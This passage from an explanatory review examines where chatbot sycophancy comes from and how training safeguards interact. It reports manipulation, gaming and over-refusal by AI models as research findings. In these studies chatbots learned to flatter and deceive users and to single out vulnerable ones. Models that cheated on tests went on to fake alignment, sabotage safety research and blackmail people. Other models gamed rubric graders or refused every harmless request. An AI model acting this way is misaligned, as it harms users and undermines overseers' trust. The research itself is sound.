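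The first and last tests both count correct answers that a model gives up under pressure, but their results for Olmo 3 differ widely. In the first, another model writes increasingly forceful rebuttals, up to an appeal to a cited source, and Olmo 3 gave up its correct answers most of the time even before preference training. The last uses brief challenges such as "Are you sure?" and includes only questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. Both tests show the same direction of change for each model, and the fall in Tülu 3 matches what Yao and colleagues found.

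Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise in Olmo 3's agreeableness to about half of its preference data, the pairs in which the developers had assumed that a large model's reply was better than a small model's. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. The pairs themselves looked harmless because only 5.9% of the preferred replies agreed with a stance the user had taken, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones.

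Training on these pairs alone still produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. When the team swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not help, which suggests that the effect came from a slight difference between the two models, spread across the whole dataset.

The problem may therefore have sources other than human judges, since no person chose between these replies. The formula from Shapira and colleagues still describes what happens when a reward favours agreement. But such a reward can apparently come from data in which the preferred replies are no more agreeable than the others, so a developer who searched the data for flattery would probably find nothing wrong.

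Human approval could still have contributed to the agreeableness that Yang and colleagues measured. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from commercial models that had already been through preference training, so a new model could pick up their agreeableness before its own preference training began. The largest late increase in the study came after preference training, when Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during its final reinforcement learning. Many of the rewards in that stage came from automatic checks of correctness.

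### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined human choices directly, using a language model to grade how far replies in three public preference datasets agreed with the user. Crowdworkers made the choices in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, and visitors to a public website made those in Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries to capture diverse values.

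| Preference data | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The team calls this preference weak and notes that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user had made a correct factual claim. In one worrying exception, when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable reply. In Community Alignment, it was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable one. The results evidently depend a great deal on who judges the replies and what the organisers ask of them.

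Even a weak preference for agreement could have a strong effect after optimisation. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, judges chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time when the two replies differed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of 0.36. With β = 3, this gap would raise agreement from 30% to about 56%. This is a rough illustration, because the 59% includes cases where the user was right. The Meta team did not train any models on the data, so its results don't show how much sycophancy these preferences would produce.

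In a second experiment, a language model judged the replies. The team chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model turn them into marking instructions. One set rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite set that played it down. The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the judge's scores.

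After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on its opposite, a difference of 2.95 points. Models trained with a neutral judge did so 37.9% of the time. The effect is small but was still growing, up from 1.7 points halfway through training. Among twenty values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

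The third experiment added information about the user to the prompt, as a chatbot's memory does. A one-paragraph profile of the user placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the user's profile from the message, the rate was only 2.4 points above normal.

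The three headline figures can't be used to rank the importance of profiles, judges and human preferences. The figures of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 describe choices between replies, while the other two measure how often a model agrees when it shouldn't. The judge experiment used one small model and a short training run, while the profile experiment used finished models, whose sensitivity to a profile may itself come from training.

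Most of the evidence is consistent with sycophancy developing gradually. A model learns from ordinary text to treat a claim in the prompt as evidence. It seems to learn to give way to objections largely, though not always, from training as an assistant, which can begin in midtraining. Optimisation then strengthens or weakens both habits, depending on which replies it rewards. A developer can therefore make a chatbot much more sycophantic by changing the reward, as OpenAI probably did, even if the habit began earlier.

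### What the tests leave out

Multiple-choice tests are precise because the correct answer is known and a program can read the model's choice. But they score only the letter the model picks, not its explanation, and Yao and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering. Counting changed answers also rewards stubbornness, because a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score for resisting pressure even if it ignored users who had good reasons to object.

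Opinion tests have no correct answer. A score of 50% in Yang and colleagues' test means that the model sides with the user as often as against them, but a higher score doesn't make any particular answer wrong. Their test of personal advice counts emotional validation as sycophantic, although a grieving person may need it. The test partly avoids this problem by including conflicts told from both sides, so a model that always sides with the speaker contradicts itself. Even tests of factual error contain odd cases, such as a prompt used by Shapira and colleagues that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

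The Meta study handles this most carefully, because it first judges whether the user's claim is valid and then whether the reply should have challenged it. Its grader, a language model, agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. However, the study's users were invented, and its method depends on someone being able to assess the claim, which is hardest when users describe their own lives.

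Before the team added any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, compared with 14% of the time with users who welcomed it. People with a fixed false belief may well resemble the first group, so an average over all users could hide the risk to them.

All of these tests are also short compared with the conversations that worried OpenAI. A model can defend every correct answer in a quiz and still encourage an angry user to send a cruel message, because that encouragement involves no factual claim. The Meta team placed 32,000-token conversations before some questions, but it wrote them in advance and graded only the final reply. The model's earlier agreement therefore could not strengthen the user's belief or change what the user said next.

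## How can the optimisation stage be made safer?

If the score being optimised favours agreement, the crudest remedy is a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which means a smaller β. But this also holds back everything the developer wanted the model to learn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a stronger penalty on models whose medical advice had become worse during training, and it restored the quality of the advice only once the models had stopped learning. Most proposals therefore change what goes into the score, who gives it, or when they give it.

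### A penalty for agreeing with a mistake

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward whenever the user has expressed a false belief and the reply agrees with it:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

Here A is 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × r) among agreeing and correcting replies. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−β × λ), and agreement stays at its starting rate exactly when the result equals m₀. Solving for λ gives

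λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is already the smaller of the two.

For the model that agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and earns a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting, m₁ is exp(β), m₀ is 1, and λ is 1 at any pressure β. The penalty cancels the reward for agreeing, so the rate stays at 30% instead of rising to 54% at β = 1 or 76% at β = 2. If 5% of corrections earn 3 instead of 0, a penalty of 0.33 is enough to prevent a rise at β = 1, and no penalty is needed at β = 2.

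The penalty changes the ordinary RLHF result as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, while ensuring that the model agrees with the false belief no more often than the starting model did. It moves probability from agreeing replies to corrections but doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group, so the model can still learn which corrections people find clear and polite.

A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This λ holds the rate of agreement steady only on average, so the rate could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

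The penalty should not apply when the user is right, so the developer has to know when that is the case. This is easy for a quiz question but may be impossible when someone says their sister is trying to control them. Penalising all agreement would make the model less likely to confirm true statements. Suppose a user is right, the starting model agrees 70% of the time, and agreeing replies score half a point more than others. At β = 1, ordinary training raises agreement to 79%, but training with a 1-point penalty on all agreement lowers it to 59%.

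The loss would be real, because people do reward warranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users had made valid factual claims, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Their grader sorts claims into seven kinds, including contested, value-based and unverifiable ones, and counts a strong objection to a valid claim as a separate fault. A penalty based on labels like these could exempt replies that accept a grieving person's account of their own feelings.

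Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and got less sycophantic replies from best-of-N selection. The weak part is the detector that supplies A. It might be another language model or a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations. A reply can endorse a bad plan without saying so, for instance by helping with it and leaving out the risks, and training will favour whatever forms of agreement the detector misses. The penalty is also designed only to stop agreement from rising, so it does not remove deference that the model picked up in midtraining or fine-tuning.

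### A limit on harm

The single λ acts as a penalty for breaking a limit, here the starting model's rate of agreement. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used this kind of penalty for harm in general. Crowdworkers marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the questions seems to have made the work easier. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

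The team trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a second model, the cost model C, on the safety judgements. C is positive for a harmful reply and negative for a harmless one. Leaving out the KL penalty, the aim is to

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

where d is the limit on average harm. To enforce the limit, the training procedure combines the two models into one score:

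R(x, y) − λ × (C(x, y) − d)

During training, the procedure raises the number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below.

Suppose d is 0 and a user who feels hopeless asks about paracetamol. In this invented example, a full account of what an overdose does scores 3 for helpfulness and has a cost of 2. A reply that gives the limit on the packet and asks how the user is doing scores 2 for helpfulness and has a cost of −1. With λ = 0.2, the totals are 2.6 and 2.2, so training favours the full account. If the average cost is then above zero, λ rises. At λ = 0.5, the totals are 2 and 2.5, so training favours the safer reply. The order changes at λ = 1/3, and the developer does not have to guess this value.

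Dai and colleagues put a model with 7 billion parameters through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's replies harmful and 2.45% of the final model's, and they also found the final model more helpful. The team also tried replacing the moving multiplier with seven fixed values between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness to the other, and GPT-4 judged even the moderate values worse than Safe RLHF. The cost model misclassified about one reply in seven in the later rounds.

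The main weakness is that the limit applies to an average. Dai and colleagues would have liked every reply to meet it, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. A model that gives 99 replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50 has an average cost of −0.49, so it meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that there is no formal guarantee that even the average will meet the limit, and proposes a version that meets it with a stated probability.

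In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) look at the whole range of costs instead. They sort each model's replies by cost, then compare the starting model's list with the new model's rank by rank, optionally giving the worst replies extra weight. In tests on a small model, 55% of replies were safe before this stage, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after a version of the new method that counts only the worst part of the range. However, the cost model that had guided the training also judged these replies. On a separate set of harmful prompts, an independent judge preferred this version's replies 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The method also adds up the ranks where the new model is better without subtracting those where it is worse, so a few replies could still be worse than before.

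Helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict less than the formula suggests. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports harmlessness win rates of 60.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning, 76.5% for Safe RLHF and 82.1% for its own method. Helpfulness rose in the same order, from 72.5% to 79.4% and 80.7%.

For a consumer chatbot, the larger problem is that the cost model scores one reply to one message, so it would miss dependence that builds slowly. Dai and colleagues left longer conversations to future work.

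### Rules in place of votes

Human judgements of safety also have faults. When OpenAI asked people to rank replies about self-harm, some favoured those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to somebody in another country. Correcting a preference like this can mean collecting the data again.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced this part of the human feedback with rules. A language model acts as grader and answers narrow yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user. Write φ₁ for the probability the grader gives to "yes" on the first question, φ₂ for the second, and so on. The reward becomes

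r(x, y) + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

where r comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To set the weights w, the team generated four replies of known quality to each prompt, for example a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer. A program then adjusted the weights so that the better of any two replies would score at least one point higher, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the questions and fit the weights again.

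The grader has to be a capable model. On examples that researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%. With the largest grader, researchers who did not know which model had written which reply reached these results:

| Safety training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
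| Human safety judgements | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

With the rules, the model was slightly less safe but avoided most of the over-refusal. Mu and colleagues prefer this result because their summary measure weighs safety and the avoidance of over-refusal equally. A developer worried about a rare but grave harm might give safety more weight. The comparison also included only 70 harmful requests, all of which called for a flat refusal. For self-harm, the policy instead required an empathetic reply that acknowledges the user's feelings and declines to discuss methods. The models were poor at this until the team increased the share of such prompts in training.

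Rules work best for qualities a grader can check in the text, such as whether a reply contains an apology. A grader can't easily tell whether the reply helped a frightened person think more clearly, and Mu and colleagues expect their method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks.

### How a rubric can bring the bias back

Developers have since extended the idea from safety to quality in general. They give a model judge a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and train on the total. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as

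score = true quality + bias + noise

and counts a taste for long answers and for sycophancy among the possible biases. Training raises the total, and if bias is the cheaper way to do it, bias grows. The rubric can also contain the bias in plain words, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, where a rubric for supportiveness took points off for challenging the user.

A rubric can do damage even without such wording. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions using a strong grader, then had three leading models compare its answers from before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they were not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual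 correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's points rewarded an answer for containing something and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead.

Weak graders make this problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the model newly learned to satisfy in each short stretch of training. With a weak grader, the share of these criteria that all three reference judges rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme form, in which judges give high marks for information that is missing from the reply.

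*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. When points are summed, a reminder to drink water can count for as much as the decision to send a child to hospital, and it is far easier to produce. A small model trained on such totals covered more of its medical checklist (up from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100), but its score on criteria written by practising doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

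The remedy is to sort the criteria into a few groups and give points for a group only if the reply meets every criterion in it. OpenAI's safe completions apply the same principle by multiplying helpfulness by safety, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on the other. Grouping the medical criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also cancels a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care, brought the doctors' score to 36.8. That is still well below the untrained model's 54.1, although the untrained model covered less of the checklist.

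A rubric for conversations with distressed people would have the same problem. If it gave separate points for showing warmth, acknowledging feelings, providing a helpline number and gently questioning a delusion, a model could skip the questioning and still score well.

### Judging a reply by what happens later

So far, every score depends only on the reply and the conversation before it. A developer could also wait to see how things turn out:

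reward = (1 − w) × approval now + w × judgement later

The man who wants praise for his plan to put his savings into a failing business might give a flattering reply 0.9 today and 0.2 a year later, and a frank one 0.6 today and 0.8 a year later (these scores are also invented). Training favours the frank reply only when w is above one third.

The GPT-4o update suggests what happens in a real product when immediate user feedback gains influence, but OpenAI had changed several things at once. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, training chatbots by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and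 using model judges to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, but a test on average users would still barely detect harm to such a small group.

In 2025, Liang, Hu and colleagues tested training a chatbot on ratings given after the evaluator had seen the consequences of its advice, for instance about what to buy. Waiting for real consequences would take too long, so they had a language model simulate them. In a study with real people, this chatbot helped users reach their goals more often than one trained on immediate ratings, and users were more satisfied with it. Shopping advice suits this method, though, because buyers soon find out whether a product does what the chatbot promised, whereas nobody can simulate with much confidence how a friendship will fare after a difficult conversation.

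Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that developers should offer at least one mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. Training for this mode would reward outcomes such as less regret, better relationships and steady progress towards a person's goals. Developers could measure several of these with established questionnaires. The argument rests partly on studies in which people readily took a chatbot's personal advice without any gain in well-being, and in which sycophantic models made users more dependent and less inclined to act for the good of others.

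User welfare is hard to score because results arrive late and developers rarely see them. Suppose a user receives 300 replies in a month and then fills in one questionnaire. Training has to spread that single score over all 300 replies, although one reply may have done most of the good and the rest of the improvement may come from something unrelated, such as a new job. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it pushes developers back towards plentiful signals, such as ratings and time spent in the app.

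There is also no agreement on what to measure. Feeling good is a poor measure because people get used to pleasant things, and some of what they value most, such as hard training for a race, is unpleasant at the time. If a company trained a chatbot on questionnaire scores instead, the chatbot could raise them by influencing how people describe their lives.

A chatbot that pursues its own idea of someone's welfare may also become overbearing. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The chatbot would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. This protects people's freedom but probably leaves out many of those most at risk, since someone certain that the neighbours are sending signals has little reason to switch on the coach. The paper is an argument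 and reports no trained model, so how such a mode would affect users remains unknown.

### Choosing which model to release

Developers train many candidate models and must decide which one, if any, to release. A test that can block a release works like the limit in Safe RLHF, because a model that fails it is rejected whatever its other scores. If the test result were only one part of a weighted total, the model's popularity could make up for the failure.

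Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI measured hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception mostly to track progress over time. It later promised that either problem, like personality problems, could block a launch, even when the only evidence is an imperfect measurement or its testers' impressions. For some releases, OpenAI also planned an earlier trial with users who volunteer to give feedback.

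Choosing between candidate models is a form of optimisation. A company that trains ten models and keeps the one users like best is applying best-of-N selection to whole models rather than replies, and it may select for flattery even if no reward favoured it during training. It is safer to discard every model that fails a blocking test first, then choose among the rest by user preference.

The tests should also be independent of the training reward. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the cheap grader, its score was at or near its highest at the end of every run. On an outside test of medical conversations, the model did best after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, so a developer who relied on the training score would have kept the worse model.

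The team also found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. They had the model write replies with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same replies were without the rubric. The gap narrows while the model is learning to meet the rubric's criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges scored the model highest.

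A single blocking test can mislead too. Mu and colleagues' first model trained on human safety judgements had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. The human data contained too few examples of needless refusals marked as bad, and this caused the problem even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The team added such examples and retrained the model. They could have caught the fault earlier by checking how the reward model ranked replies of known quality, which takes far less time than a full training run.

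A launch test for sycophancy likewise needs matching conversations in which the user is right, so that stubborn models don't pass.

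## How do safeguards at different stages affect one another?

Developers test the finished model before launch, and its behaviour depends on all the stages of training together. Most experiments test one safeguard at a time, but some follow a model from one stage to the next. In those experiments, the same safeguard can help or do harm, depending on what the model learned earlier and what developers teach it later.

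### The pull of pretraining

Safety training uses far less text than pretraining, which may be why it is easy to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a safety-trained model drifts back towards its pretrained behaviour when somebody fine-tunes it a little further, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their measure of how well a model still fits a dataset is the dataset's length when compressed using the model, divided by its original length. A lower ratio means a better fit, because an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

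Let |D₁| be the size of the pretraining data and |D₂| the size of the much smaller safety data. The theorem in the paper concerns a small amount of new training data that resembles neither. As the new data grows, the model fits both older datasets less well, but its fit to the safety data worsens faster, by a factor of roughly |D₁| / |D₂|. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much text, the safety behaviour deteriorates about 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more. In their formula, the size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring:

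|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here Δ is the change in the KL divergence between the model and each dataset. The proof assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which the team regards as the main theoretical weakness. It also treats all the data as one mixture, so it does not account for the order of the training stages.

The experiments follow that order. In one, the team fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training were the safest at first, but they got worse faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off, as the theory predicts once a model is close to its pretrained state. The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

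Another experiment used copies of a model saved at three points during fine-tuning. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy on an earlier copy's replies gave a lower error than the reverse. However, some of the differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and a later copy has already been in the earlier state, which could make it easier to return there regardless of what happened in pretraining.

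Elasticity fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that harmless further training disabled a safeguard added after pretraining but did not restore the knowledge that a filter had kept out. But the larger dataset doesn't always have more influence. In the shipping experiment, 164 conflicting examples reversed most of the effect of 190 million tokens about a charter. The effect evidently depends on how directly the examples bear on the decision as well as how many there are, and the theorem doesn't account for that directness. Ji and colleagues also used unsafe data chosen to oppose the earlier training, on models much smaller than commercial ones, so their results don't show how much safety an ordinary product update would remove.

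### Toxic text that makes correction easier

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the lasting influence of pretraining is a good reason to remove everything unpleasant from the corpus. The researchers trained Olmo models of one billion parameters on a constant amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the corpus. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity while it is in use.

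The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about minorities and other groups.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on ranked pairs of replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

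The 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but after every correction it was less toxic than the model trained on clean data. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough examples of a concept to represent it separately from others. They define the entanglement of a concept i as the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j, where vᵢ and vⱼ are unit vectors that represent the concepts in the model's activations. A value near 1 means that the model can hardly change one concept without changing another. In a toy network, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the network saw more examples of it. In the language models, training on 4chan text also allowed simple classifiers to detect toxicity more accurately from the activations.

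The advantage has limits. Above 10% 4chan text, toxicity under steering rose again. Strong steering also harmed the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than it harmed the clean model's. At settings that did about equal damage, the 4chan model scored 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8 on the test in the table, but its advantage disappeared on a second test, where it scored 14.3 against 13.3. Adding the toxic text improved the results of supervised fine-tuning, the correction closest to what most developers do first, by less than two points.

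*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to produce toxicity but also worse at recognising it.

These findings are compatible with the case for filtering out weapons biology, because that filter removes knowledge, while this one is meant to change conduct. A chatbot can decline to help make a virus without knowing how to make one, but it has to recognise cruelty to avoid it. The same probably holds for manipulation or encouragement to starve oneself. A chatbot that had never read examples of these might not notice them in a user's account of a relationship, or in its own replies. To change conduct, it therefore seems better to keep some of the harmful text and label or rewrite it, as Maini and colleagues did, than to delete it all.

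### Warmth at the expense of accuracy

Desirable qualities can also conflict within post-training, as the reward signals in the GPT-4o update apparently did. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested one such conflict by changing only the tone of a model's replies.

The researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from one with 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. Then they asked the models questions that had known answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

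The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

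When the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. Warm replies were also shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only to 7 points. A developer who tested only refusals, knowledge and mathematics would have missed the problem, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and, apart from the smallest, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

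Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate warmth with inaccuracy from their training text, because people often soften the truth to be kind, or from human judges who rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, without any new training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, which suggests that the models already associated the two to some extent.

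The result raises serious concerns about companion chatbots, whose makers often use simple fine-tuning of this kind. It is harder to apply to the largest products, because their developers use more elaborate post-training and because messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they did not test either approach.

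### Narrow training that spreads

Warmth training changed a trait closely related to warmth. In other experiments, a fault in one narrow task has spread to subjects with no obvious connection to it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount the best-known case in *Conditional misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. Models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

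In the original tests, the same code did not have this effect when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Betley and colleagues attributed this to the request, which explains the bad code without implying malice by the assistant. Without such a request, the model apparently learns that the assistant is the kind of character who would harm a user.

Later work supports this explanation and traces the character back to pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect in many subject areas, under reinforcement learning, and in models with no safety training. It identifies patterns of internal activity that correspond to misaligned characters, and strengthening or weakening them changes how misaligned the model is. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026)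 searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on instructions and replies with the same content did.

The model's state before fine-tuning also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The same flawed data might therefore affect two chatbots differently.

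Filtering fine-tuning data may not prevent unwanted traits from spreading between models. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Developers now take many training examples from other models, so a filter that checks only the examples' content could let an unwanted trait through.

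Reinforcement learning can start the same process without any bad examples. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks where cheating also earned the reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat went on to fake good behaviour, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread from cheating to wider misalignment in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, as well as hints about how to cheat. Once the model had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned in other situations, including ones where it could blackmail somebody or frame a colleague. Its misalignment did not increase in runs where it never learned to cheat. Nobody has shown that a chatbot trained to win approval by flattery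 would change in the same way, but flattery is also a way to earn a reward without doing the task well.

### Allowing the behaviour during training

The most obvious way to stop the spread is to fix the tasks so that cheating is no longer rewarded, but developers can't find every loophole. Another approach, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed or expected there, and to leave out this instruction when the model is in use.

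*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters to illustrate how training prompts can affect what a model learns. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it after training, GPT-4.1 answered in English, often still in capitals.

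The likely reason is that training changes a model little when the model already gives an example a high probability. Training raises the probability p of each example by reducing the error, −log p. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish reply from 1% to 95% (the figures are invented). The error falls from 4.6 to 0.05 before any training, so training then does little to make the model reply in Spanish in general. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those.

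The same method, with the training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets, including the insecure code. The models still learned the narrow habits. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the flaw in the code had no such effect.

A parallel study, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), applied the idea to sycophancy. It used mathematics problems in which the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn to agree instead of checking. For Gemma 2B, a small open model, most training prompts that stated the user was correct made it less likely to confirm wrong answers later, including on other tasks. Instructions to praise the user did not work, and neither did irrelevant ones such as "Answer in English."

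This method looks promising for consumer chatbots, but developers have to know in advance which behaviour to inoculate against. They might not have thought to try it on the harmless-looking preference data that Blank and colleagues studied. Wichers and colleagues also found that the method sometimes made models comply more with harmful requests, and that longer training could reduce its benefit.

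Both 2025 studies covered only supervised fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested several remedies in reinforcement learning and found inoculation prompting the most reliable, and Anthropic has used it in training its production models. With prompts such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", Jose and Stastny's model still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. But a group at the UK AI Security Institute, whose 2026 results Jose and Stastny cite, measured no benefit in the models it tested. The method's success evidently depends on details that researchers don't yet understand.

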